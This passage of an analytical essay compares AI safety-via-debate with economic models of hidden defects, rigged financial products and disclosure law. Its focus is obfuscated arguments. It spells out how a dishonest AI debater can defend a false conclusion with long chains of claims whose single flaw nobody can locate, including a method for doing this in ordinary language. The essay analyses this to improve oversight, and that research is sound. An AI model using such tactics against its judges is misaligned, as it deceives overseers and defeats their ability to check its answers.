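In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture behind many claims that particular problems are hard. This removes the support for some related results. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023), for example, cites a proof that finding dense subgraphs is hard if the hypothesis is true. The refutation does not show that P equals NP or provide a shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule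 of computer science?* Arora and colleagues assume directly that the planted problem is hard, without deriving this from the hypothesis, so the refutation alone doesn't settle whether they are right.

### Finding the cluster afterwards

In the simple model, buyers can find the cluster once the loans have come due. Every loan in a lemon class has defaulted, which almost never happens in a good class. Buyers can therefore tell which classes were lemons and count how many each product contained.

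Arora and colleagues then make the lemons harder to recognise. The default rate of a good class now ranges from 20% to 80%, and that of a lemon class from 50% to 80%. Lemons still default more often on average (65% against 50%), but half of the good classes fall in the same range as the lemons. Buyers would see that they had earned less than expected, but might not be able to show which products the seller had rigged.

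The evidence for this second result is weaker. The proof covers only a slightly different kind of random graph, and it assumes that a dense cluster someone has added to such a graph is hard to locate. In that version, buyers may be able to tell that the graph isn't random but still be unable to find the cluster.

### Products that resist tampering

A seller can rig these products because a fairly small number of lemons decides whether they pay. In the 2009 version, Arora and colleagues suggest two payment rules that are harder to manipulate. Under the first, a product pays according to whether the number of defaults is odd or even. As long as one loan has a 50% chance of defaulting, odd and even are equally likely, however many of the other loans are lemons. But an extra default can increase the payment, which is strange for investors, and a seller who controls the last loan to come due can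 decide the result.

The second rule puts the loans into groups of three and takes the majority result in each group. It then puts those results into groups of three and repeats this until one result is left. With 6,561 loans, changing the outcome takes on the order of 256 lemons, compared with about 81 under a simple count. The seller must therefore plant a denser cluster, and according to the paper, buyers could detect it once the loans had come due.

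*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes fixing the graph in advance. Checking an arbitrary graph for dense clusters may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require sellers to use one of these graphs, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers. Buyers would then only have to check that the seller had followed the design.

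The seller can still choose where each asset class goes in the graph, but gains little from this. Zuckerman uses graphs called expanders, in which any small set of classes is spread over nearly as many products as possible. For example, ten classes that each appear in 20 products have 200 links, and the design might guarantee that those links reach at least 180 different products. This prevents the seller from concentrating the lemons, though it doesn't reduce their number.

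Lipton suggests that the buyer and seller could instead generate the random assignment together. The seller must not be able to influence the result. Zuckerman points out that if the seller derives the assignment from the current time, it can try many different times and keep the most profitable assignment.

### Flaws with and without a trapdoor

The bank in the first example knows which 40 classes are lemons and which 100 products it put them in. This list is a trapdoor, a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible search easy. Anyone who obtains the list can prove within minutes that the cluster exists by comparing the list with the public graph. The cluster is strong evidence of fraud because a random assignment would almost never produce one like it.

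Buyers who can't find the cluster by searching can therefore try to get the list. A court can demand the bank's records, a regulator can question its staff, and an employee can leak the list for a reward. One commenter on Princeton CITP's post thought deliberate loading would be hard to prove "absent internal memos". Arora and colleagues consider a contract that makes the seller pay a large fine if anyone later finds a dense cluster. If searching is infeasible, that threat depends mostly on someone revealing where to look.

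No such list exists for an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater never learned which of its subclaims were false. Cross-examination, a reward for confessing, or even a complete record of what the debater knows could at most reveal that it believes its conclusion is wrong.

| Remedy in the market | Does it depend on a trapdoor? | Would it help with an obfuscated argument? |
| --- | --- | --- |
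| Questioning the seller, seizing records or rewarding a leak | Yes | It could reveal that the debater doubts its conclusion, but not which step is false |
| A fine if someone finds the cluster | Mostly, when searching is infeasible | No, because nobody can find the false step |
| Random assignment that the seller can't influence | No | Not directly, because nobody assembles an argument at random |
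| A payment rule that a few lemons can't swing | No | Possibly, if the judge accepts only arguments that can withstand a few false steps |
| A fixed graph with no dense clusters | No | Possibly, if there are similar limits on how an argument's steps may depend on each other |

The last two remedies work without anyone finding the flaw, because they limit the harm a hidden flaw can do. An equivalent rule for debate would also require the judge to reject some correct arguments, because some correct arguments depend on every step.

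A hard-to-find flaw in a debate can have a trapdoor, since a dishonest debater could deliberately put one false step into a long argument and remember where it is. The honest debater might find it as hard to locate as a flaw in an obfuscated argument, but questioning the dishonest debater or a leak could expose it. The judge would see no difference between the two kinds of argument, so failing to get an answer by questioning doesn't show that an argument is sound.

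Markets can also contain hidden flaws without a trapdoor. Arora and colleagues mention a seller who must assemble products under so many constraints that it may not know whether they contain a dense cluster. If the contract includes a fine for such clusters, a buyer who finds one by luck or heavy computation can collect the fine from a seller who did nothing wrong. This seller is closer to the dishonest debater because neither can point to the flaw, but the seller may sincerely believe its products are sound.

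*The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, by Braverman and Pasricha, shows that working out what a compound option is worth can be infeasible even when nobody has private information or is trying to deceive anyone. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price, and a compound option is an option on another option. The party with more computing power may have an advantage in pricing them. More computing power could also help a debater find the false step in an obfuscated argument.

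## An argument about a 617-digit number: nobody knows the false step

A bank that rigs its products can keep a secret list of the lemons, but nobody has such a list in the simplest example of an obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano give. The example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. The number is the product of two large primes, which the company kept no record of and nobody has found since.

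In the example, two AI systems debate whether RSA-2048 is prime. The honest debater says it isn't, and offers a test for primes with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it is. It picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above X except itself. If both claims were true, the number would be prime.

### Why nobody can name the false claim

Both debaters know the number is composite (not prime), because a computer can test for this without finding a factor. One such test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. When n is 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A laptop can run the test on RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second.

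At least one of the dishonest debater's claims must therefore be false. The example is simpler if the claims cover only possible factors up to the number's square root. The smaller of the two primes must be in that range and the larger one can't be, so exactly one claim is false. For 91, the dishonest debater would claim there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Anyone can find the false claim by trying eight numbers. The square root of RSA-2048 has 309 digits, so nobody can try every number up to it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the factor is equally likely to be above or below it.

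An honest debater who could always tell which claim was false would be able to factor the number. It could split the range covered by the false claim in two, say which half contained the factor, and repeat. Each answer would halve the range, so about 1,024 answers would leave only the factor. A computer can do 1,024 splits almost instantly, so all the difficulty of factoring must lie in giving the right answers.

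In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the opponent knows which half to dispute. Here, the honest debater can only say that one of the two claims is wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the honest side's proof has a mistake somewhere.

### Twenty halvings and a thousand checks

Splitting the ranges further doesn't help the honest debater. Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest one can divide its range in half and say that neither half contains a factor. If the debaters split every range in half for 20 rounds, they would have 1,048,576 claims, one of them false. But a debate follows only one branch, so an honest debater who guesses at each split has one chance in 1,048,576 of reaching the false claim.

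The judge could ignore the debaters and check final claims at random. This works for short arguments and quickly stops working for longer ones.

| Halvings | Final claims | Chance that 1,000 random checks include the false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.0001% |

A judge who checks a small sample of claims and finds no mistake learns almost nothing about whether the argument is sound. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument with 1,048,576 final claims is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. After checking 1,000 claims and finding no mistake, the judge should be 50.02% confident that the argument is sound.

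These figures understate the judge's difficulty in the factoring example, because each final range still contains more than 10^302 numbers, and nobody could check even one such range. In a debate about an ordinary subject, each final claim would be simple enough for a person to assess, and the only problem would be that there are too many of them.

### The same trick in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also show the problem without prime numbers, in a second version that uses only the rules of logic. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false conclusion, F. It picks a statement A that both sides think has a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and a debater who doesn't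 know whether A is true can't tell which.

The factoring argument has this form. A is "there is no factor in the lower half", and F is "the number is prime".

If the opponent disputes a claim, the dishonest debater defends it with a new statement. To defend A, it picks another statement B with a 50% chance of being true. It then claims that B implies A (claim 1.1), and that if B implies A, then A is true (claim 1.2). To defend "A implies F", it picks a statement C. It claims that C implies "A implies F" (claim 2.1), and that if it does, then A implies F (claim 2.2). Exactly one of these four claims is false, and which one depends on statements whose truth nobody knows.

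| Is A true? | Is the other statement true? | False claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are unrelated, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Another round reduces this to 12.5%, and the debater can continue indefinitely. It has to defend only the claim in dispute, so it needs only one new uncertain statement per round, or 20 for a 20-round debate.

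Claims like 2.2 would make any judge suspicious. Barnes and Christiano describe a less conspicuous method for use in ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then repeats this for the subclaim. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected many relevant false claims that it is allowed to assume, which make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

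### Why the factoring example is easy to distrust

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater can point out that the proof behind the primality test is fairly short, and that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. If the dishonest debater can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but the honest debater's failure to find a factor isn't evidence that none exists. A judge could also ban arguments that depend on problems known to be hard. A reader commenting on their post asked why the judge couldn't just check the honest side's whole proof, which seems a fair point for this example.

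They expect less obvious cases to be harder to deal with, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Although experts could read every line of the proof, their failure to find a mistake was weaker evidence that it was correct than it must have seemed.

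### Has anyone factored RSA-2048?

The example also assumes that factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, and AI has recently helped people factor smaller numbers. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and factored a 270-digit challenge number called RSA-896. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

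The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the best known method for ordinary computers would take roughly a trillion GPU-years, about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. On 1 December 2026, the site listed RSA-2048 as unbroken. A large enough quantum computer could factor it, but nobody has built one.

In late November, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, an encryption system that relies on factoring being hard. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours were false and that the results Anthropic then published concern a different kind of encryption. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the affected systems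 but saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends on what the debaters can compute at the time. In August 2026, a dishonest debater could have claimed that RSA-896 was prime and split the possible factors into a million ranges, and its opponent would have had no reply. A month later, the opponent could have looked up the factors and identified the false claim. The formal-logic version would still work even if there were a fast method of factoring, as long as there were other statements neither debater could settle.

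### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano were testing debate with people in place of AI systems, and came across the problem when debaters tried hard to win with wrong answers.

The debaters knew a good deal of physics and had thought in advance about the problems, which involved things such as icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who knew much less physics. The first judges often paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem themselves, which is the position people would be in when judging very capable AI systems.

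Some questions turned out to be ambiguous, and debates could get stuck on what they meant, so the researchers appointed someone to answer questions about the wording. This person didn't see the debate or know the right answer.

Barnes and Christiano drew the arguments as trees. The question is at the top, with subquestions below it whose answers are supposed to imply the answer above. Each subquestion has its own subquestions, and so on. A dishonest tree contains a flaw if some answer doesn't follow from the answers below it, or if one of the dishonest answers is clearly worse than the honest alternative. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every subquestion. At the early branches, it wasn't even clear which half of the tree contained the flaw. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had spread the doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, as someone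 would who knew only that the conclusion was wrong.

The honest trees looked much the same. In the two published examples, each tree already had 20 to 30 subquestions, with much of the argument still to come. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was over an answer that one side gave a probability of about 96% and the other about 100%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such points, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. The honest debater also expected to lose if the debate turned to one subquestion about the icebergs, because they hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia passages would support the answer.

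Small doubts add up over a long argument. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps and a judge is 99% sure of each, the conclusion is only 74% likely to be right. With 300 steps, the figure is 5%. A judge who is careful about each step will therefore reject many long arguments that are correct.

Barnes and Christiano considered two signs by which a judge might recognise an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached its answer. An honest expert may also have to construct a different argument for the judge, having used intuition or a shortcut that a layperson wouldn't accept. The second is that the argument is long and fails if a single step is wrong, which is also true of many honest arguments.

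These debates are a reason to take the problem of obfuscated arguments seriously, but the evidence from them is suggestive at best and doesn't show how often the problem would occur. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can do this. They had constructed a number of such arguments and judged from looking at them that a practised debater could produce them in general. When a reader of the original post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The post gives no figures for how often obfuscated arguments persuaded the judges.

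### What cross-examination can catch

The researchers had added rules to stop other dishonest tactics, and Barnes was most pleased with cross-examination, which means questioning a saved copy of a debater. She explained it to Filan with an example from the iceberg problem, in which the iceberg contained an air bubble. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the bubble together, whichever suited that part of its argument. A judge who saw only one part would not notice the switch.

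A copy of the debater saved when it first used the phrase can't tell which meaning would be more convenient. If the copy chooses at random, the opponent can ask it several times and show the judge the contradictory answers. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent can predict that answer and attack the part of the argument where that meaning fails.

People can't save copies of themselves, so the researchers sometimes let a debater go back and revise an argument after an unexpected answer. They also proposed having a teammate read the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answer the questions.

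Cross-examination works against the iceberg tactic because the debater has to change its story to win, but the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example never has to. If the opponent asks a saved copy of this debater whether the number has a factor in a certain range, the copy will say no, and it will say the same about every other range. These answers are consistent with one another and contradict only the fact that the number is composite, which the two sides are already arguing about.

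The small penalty for choosing which claim to examine next also stops working when nobody knows where the flaw is. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is incurs the penalty a few times, exposes the flaw and gains more than it lost. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps incurring the penalty and finds nothing. When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater also keeps incurring the penalty and almost always finds nothing.

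The scoring rules at least let the honest debater describe its position accurately. It can say that "no factor below X" is 50% likely, and that if this claim is true, "no factor above X" is certainly false. Giving each claim 50% separately would leave out that they can't both be true. But the judge can't check the debater's statement without already accepting that the number is composite.

### Which arguments a judge can trust

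Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on a debate only when checking steps at random would probably have found a flaw. This is true of two kinds of argument: those short enough for the debaters to check all or nearly all of the steps, and robust ones, which remain correct unless many of their steps are wrong.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a wrong conclusion when the argument is robust. Take an argument with 1,048,576 steps whose conclusion fails only if at least 1% of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, 300 random checks will find a false step about 95% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for an argument of the same length whose conclusion is overturned by its only false step. A robust argument is like a financial product that a few lemons can't ruin, because the judge doesn't need to find every flaw.

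This is a much more limited role for debate than researchers had hoped. With cross-examination, debaters with unlimited computing power could in theory settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, including many that no real computer could write out. For debaters with realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at a class of problems called MA, where one side can write down a complete proof of manageable length and a checker who can make random choices can verify it in a reasonable time. A reader suggested requiring both debaters to write out their whole argument before the debate begins. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

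They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step, because they have learned from experience which approaches work. AI systems learn in a similar way. Barnes described to Filan how a debater might defend a rule of thumb that had worked well throughout its training. It could state how well the rule had worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute either figure. But neither debater remembers the data in that much detail, so an opponent may have good reason to doubt the overall figure without knowing which half to challenge. This is the same difficulty as in the RSA-2048 argument, but in a much more ordinary setting.

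### Steps that AI systems can judge and people can't

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, restate the problem in terms of complexity theory, using oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in one step. In their basic model, the oracle stands for human judgement. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells it to leave out studies with clear flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, so the system predicts what a person would say about each study and writes down all its predictions. A second system identifies one as wrong, and a person checks only that one.

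This protocol works well when a person can judge each step. The honest system needs to do little more work than answering the question would take, even if the dishonest one does far more, and the number of human checks doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

AI systems may also rely on steps that people can't judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle, which represents what the debaters have learned and can answer yes, no or "I don't know". Each answer can be broken down into a longer series of steps that a person could judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that each break down into 1,000 smaller ones. Writing out all the smaller steps would take a million steps. In a debate, the first system can write out the 1,000 large steps, the second can dispute one of them, and the first then has to break down only that one, which makes 2,000 steps in all.

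The saving depends on the second system being able to identify which step to dispute. The first system can answer yes or no to questions where the oracle's answer is "I don't know". If one of the first system's 1,000 answers is false and neither system can tell which, the second must have every step broken down to be sure of finding it, which again takes a million steps. The RSA-2048 argument has this structure because the dishonest debater says "no factor" about ranges where its honest answer would be "I don't know".

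Seen this way, the honest debater can catch its opponent bluffing even if nobody can find the false step. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the honest debater could multiply two large primes and show the product to a fresh copy of its opponent. If the copy says that this number has no factors either, the honest debater reveals the primes, which proves that its opponent makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. The honest debater holds the trapdoor here, whereas the bank held it in the financial example.

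There are two difficulties. First, the copy might recognise the planted problem, or simply answer "I don't know". That answer would count against the dishonest debater only if the judge accepted that the planted problem was about as hard as the original, and the researchers couldn't say in general when a judge should. Second, some problems can't be planted. For example, if a puzzle asks for an input that a scrambling function turns into an output of a required form, even the person who sets it has no easy way to produce one with a known solution. Their later protocol, prover-estimator debate, deals with the honest debater's doubt directly, without requiring anyone to find the flaw.

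### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Obfuscated arguments may be rare outside number theory, or people might be able to learn to recognise them. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post argues that such arguments are harder to construct than they look, because the chance of error has to be spread thinly over many steps that don't contradict each other. This is easy with ranges of possible factors because each range is unrelated to the next. In most subjects, facts are connected, so a long series of false or doubtful claims may soon conflict with something the honest debater knows.

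According to a reply to that comment, mild versions of the problem are probably common but can be overcome. Suppose a system recommends the cheapest flight it has found but suspects that a longer search would turn up a cheaper one. An opponent with more time can find that flight and show it to the judge. Factoring is different because a search produces nothing useful until it succeeds. A shopper who visits twice as many shops will usually find a somewhat better price, which is why obfuscation in markets tends to cost buyers a limited amount. A debater who checks twice as many ranges only raises the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million. The question for debate is how many subjects are like factoring rather than flight search.

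The physics debates give some support to both sides. Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments about mechanics sometimes looked suspicious to her, for instance because they avoided the simpler approach of reasoning about energy. She knew less about quantum physics and would have had no idea which approaches were reasonable there, and the judge is usually in that position. An honest debater could try to debate separately whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano regard this as the obvious next step, but they worry that the debater's reasons would come from experience and be hard to defend one step at a time.

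*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, but its debates allowed free discussion. Barnes and Christiano had already observed that obfuscation is less obviously useful in that setting, because a dishonest debater has easier tactics. Stricter rules remove those tactics, so obfuscated arguments may become more common as debate protocols improve. AI systems may also be better than people at constructing them.

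A set of questions on which a dishonest system can reliably win in this way would let researchers see which subjects the questions come from and whether judges can learn to spot the arguments. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the same research agenda that invited economists to study debate, calls for such a dataset.

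## Sellers who may not know the defect: disclosure, testing and liability

Unlike the hotel and the bank, many sellers don't know whether they have a defect to hide. A homeowner may never have had her foundations surveyed, and a drug company may not have run the trial that would reveal a side effect. Economists have modelled such sellers since the 1980s. These sellers resemble a dishonest debater more closely than the hotel or the bank does, because they too may not know where to find the defect they leave unmentioned.

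### When silence may mean ignorance

Unravelling requires buyers to know that every seller has something to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. In the model, managers reveal good news and hide bad news.

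The honey market works the same way. Suppose a jar can be worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only half the sellers have had their honey tested. A seller with a certificate can show it or hide it, and a seller without one can't prove he has none. If buyers took silence as a sign of ignorance, they would pay the average, $50, for a silent seller's jar. The owner of a $30 jar would then hide his certificate. When sellers like him stay silent, the average value of silent sellers' jars drops below $50, so the price falls, and the owner of a $45 jar does better by showing his certificate.

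The price settles where a seller whose jar is worth exactly that much doesn't care whether he shows his certificate. To find it, measure value from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a seller is informed and x the price of a silent seller's jar. Uninformed sellers make up 1 − p of the market, and their jars are worth 1/2 on average. Informed sellers with jars worth less than x make up px of the market, and theirs are worth x/2 on average. The price equals the average value of both groups together:

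x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Jung and Kwon's general equation, which Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) restate in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, gives the same thresholds, 0.41 when p is 0.5 and 0.24 when p is 0.9.

| Sellers who have tested | Price of a silent seller's jar | Silent sellers who are hiding a certificate |
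| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $49 | 5% |
| 50% | $41 | 29% |
| 90% | $24 | 68% |
| 99% | $9 | 90% |

Informed sellers with poor honey can hide among even a few ignorant ones. When 99% of sellers have tested, those with jars worth less than $9 can still do so. The ignorant sellers lose money as a result, since their jars are worth $50 on average but sell for less. They would gladly prove that they know nothing, but *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) assumes that no private auditor could certify this. A state is better able to check, because it can compel people to testify and hand over documents.

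Outside news sometimes exposes a seller who has been withholding information. If a rumour of contamination lowers the price of silent sellers' jars to $20, the owner of a $30 jar will show his certificate, and buyers will realise that he had it all along. Jung and Kwon describe managers who expose themselves in the same way when bad news from elsewhere makes investors fear something worse than the truth.

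### A critic who finds nothing

In a debate, the opponent acts as the critic of an argument. A critic who has found a flaw will point it out, because that wins the debate. If the critic names no flaw, either the argument is sound or the critic has missed a flaw. The judge's conclusion should depend on d, the probability that this critic would find a flaw if there were one.

Suppose half of 2,000 arguments are flawed. A critic with d = 0.9 finds 900 of the 1,000 flaws, leaving 1,100 arguments with no known flaw, of which 100 (9%) are flawed. A critic with d = 0.001 finds one flaw and leaves 1,999 arguments, of which 999 (almost 50%) are flawed. With even starting odds, the chance of a flaw after a failed search is (1 − d)/(2 − d). For any starting odds, a failed search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d. A judge who starts at four to one in favour of a flaw should therefore still put the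 chance at 29% after a critic with d = 0.9 finds nothing.

In these terms, Barnes and Christiano count an argument as obfuscated only if the honest debater also can't convince the judge that d is high. The judge needs a separate value of d for each side's argument. In the debate about RSA-2048, d is high for the proof behind the primality test and close to zero for the claims about factors.

Adding critics helps only if each has a reasonable chance of finding an existing flaw (d). If ten critics search independently and all find nothing, the odds of a flaw fall by a factor of 1,024 when d = 0.5, but by only about 1% when d = 0.001. Copies of one AI system would do worse than these figures suggest, because they would probably miss the same flaws.

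The judge also has to know d. Dye assumes that investors know p, and Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that he doesn't explain how they learned it. Researchers could estimate d by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many a critic catches. But that estimate applies to planted errors, and a dishonest debater will look for arguments where d is far lower. If a critic catches 90% of planted errors but almost none of those in obfuscated arguments, a judge who relied on the 90% figure would put the chance of a flaw at 9% when it was close to 50%.

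A search could sometimes prove an argument either sound or flawed. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models tests of this type for a product that may be unsafe. If the tests are inconclusive, the right conclusion depends on which proof was more likely to turn up. Suppose a year of trials would prove a safe drug safe half the time and an unsafe drug unsafe a fifth of the time. An inconclusive year should then lower confidence that the drug is safe from 50% to about 38%. With the two rates reversed, confidence should rise to about 62%. When an argument is too long for either side to check fully, both rates are close to zero, so a long, inconclusive debate should barely change the judge's mind.

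### Choosing not to test

Sellers in Dye's model can't control whether they are informed, but in other models they decide whether to find out. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) models sellers who can test their products for free. According to Polinsky and Shavell, these sellers always test and disclose, even when no law requires it.

The honey market shows why sellers would choose to test, and why a law might discourage them. Suppose nobody has tested yet, a test costs $10, and a silent seller's jar sells for $50. A seller who tests has a 50% chance of learning that his jar is worth more than $50, by $25 on average. If the result is bad, he can hide it and still get $50. Testing therefore raises his expected revenue by $12.50, which is more than the test costs, so he tests. As more sellers test, the price of silent sellers' jars falls and testing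 becomes more attractive, until everyone has tested and buyers assume the worst about any jar whose seller is silent.

Now suppose a law requires sellers to disclose every test result, and inspectors can enforce it. A seller who discloses nothing must not have tested, so his jar sells for the average, $50. A seller who tests also receives $50 on average, because he has to reveal bad results as well as good ones. No seller will therefore spend $10 on a test, and the duty to disclose leaves buyers with no information.

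Whether this is a loss depends on how the information can be used. The honey tastes the same whether or not anyone has tested it, so the tests only waste $10 per jar. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that can raise an item's value, for example by telling a buyer what to repair. It concludes that sellers who may keep quiet have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable, so less testing is no cause for concern in its model.

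Polinsky and Shavell are less sure about the duty to disclose. In their model, firms sell products that may harm people, and information about the risk helps consumers decide whether to buy, but a firm doesn't capture all of this benefit. If demand is linear, a firm that must disclose its results receives only half the social value of testing, so it tests too little. Allowing firms to hide bad results gives them a stronger incentive to test and brings more good results to light, although consumers may then buy dangerous products that they would have avoided. They find that either rule can be better.

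Even when tests are free, a seller may stop testing early if others will see the results. In an example based on Herresthal's model, a regulator wants at least 80% confidence that a drug is safe, while the company that makes it is content with 50%. Inconclusive trials have lowered confidence to exactly 80%. If the company must publish every trial, it stops here, since another inconclusive trial could lead the regulator to withdraw the drug. If it can test in private, it may continue, and it will want to withdraw the drug itself if it finds proof of danger. Herresthal shows that secrecy can leave both sides better off when their standards are far apart. When the standards are close, the company would have tested even if it had to publish the results, and secrecy harms the regulator.

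### A seller who already suspects something

The dishonest debater knows at least that its conclusion is false. The closest market model is in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017). In its example, a woman who has lived in her house for ten years suspects that there is water beneath it, which could damage the foundations. She could hire a surveyor to find out. Buyers know only how common the problem is in the area.

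Her suspicion changes the effect of a duty to disclose. Suppose a survey is useful mainly because the owner can then repair the damage. The houses most worth surveying are then the ones most likely to have water. But their owners avoid surveys so that buyers will mistake them for owners with less to worry about, while owners who expect good news pay for surveys to set themselves apart. The duty therefore leads to surveys of the houses where they are less useful.

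A similar duty in debate would require each debater to report any flaw it knew of in its own argument. A dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument could comply without reporting anything if it didn't know where the flaw was, while an honest debater that had checked its work carefully might have to report several small mistakes. The rule would therefore reward both debaters for not checking their arguments.

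Questioning wouldn't change this. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a legal right to stay silent does little to protect a seller if the buyer can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. The homeowner who avoided the survey can truthfully say no, and so can the debater if asked about any particular step. It would be better to ask whether the debater believes its conclusion, but one that doesn't will lose if it answers truthfully.

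Bar-Gill and Porat consider a rule that bears on that problem. Under it, the seller must reveal what she knows, but only after the contract is final, so she keeps the price and the buyer learns what to repair. A debater could similarly be asked about its conclusion after the judge had fixed both scores. A truthful answer could not then lower its score in that debate, and would give the judge the one useful thing the debater knows. But the debater would gain nothing by being truthful either, and could again have a reason to lie if later training used its answers.

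### Penalties for knowing and penalties for being wrong

Many legal rules about defects depend on what the seller knew. In *Weintraub v. Krobatsch* (1974), a New Jersey case that Bar-Gill and Porat cite, the court required property sellers to disclose defects they knew about if buyers couldn't readily see them. Fraud also depends on the speaker's state of mind. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a leading English case, the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true.

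A homeowner who suspects a water problem and says nothing is probably safe from a fraud claim, but a dishonest debater would not be, because it asserts a conclusion it knows is false and steps it thinks are only 50% likely to be true. Proving the fraud would be hard, though, since it requires showing that a statement was false and that the speaker didn't believe it. A judge who could show that the conclusion was false, or reliably tell what the debater believed about it, would have little need for the debate.

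Heavier penalties for hiding information can also make sellers disclose less often. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) shows this over a wide range of penalties, in a model where an investigator sometimes catches sellers withholding what they knew and makes them compensate the buyer. Sellers who knew nothing pay no damages.

In the honey market with half the sellers informed, suppose the investigator catches half of those who hide a certificate, and each one caught must repay the buyer's overpayment. A silent seller's jar now comes with a chance of compensation, so its price rises from $41 to $45. The owner of a $43 jar used to show his certificate. Now he hides it, because he receives $45 and expects to pay only $1 in damages. Withholding is unprofitable only when the expected damages are larger than the overpayment.

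This effect shouldn't occur in debate, because a judge receives no compensation when a debater is penalised and so has no reason to value a doubtful argument more highly. But a penalty for hiding a known false step would still not work as intended, because it would never apply to a debater that knew of none.

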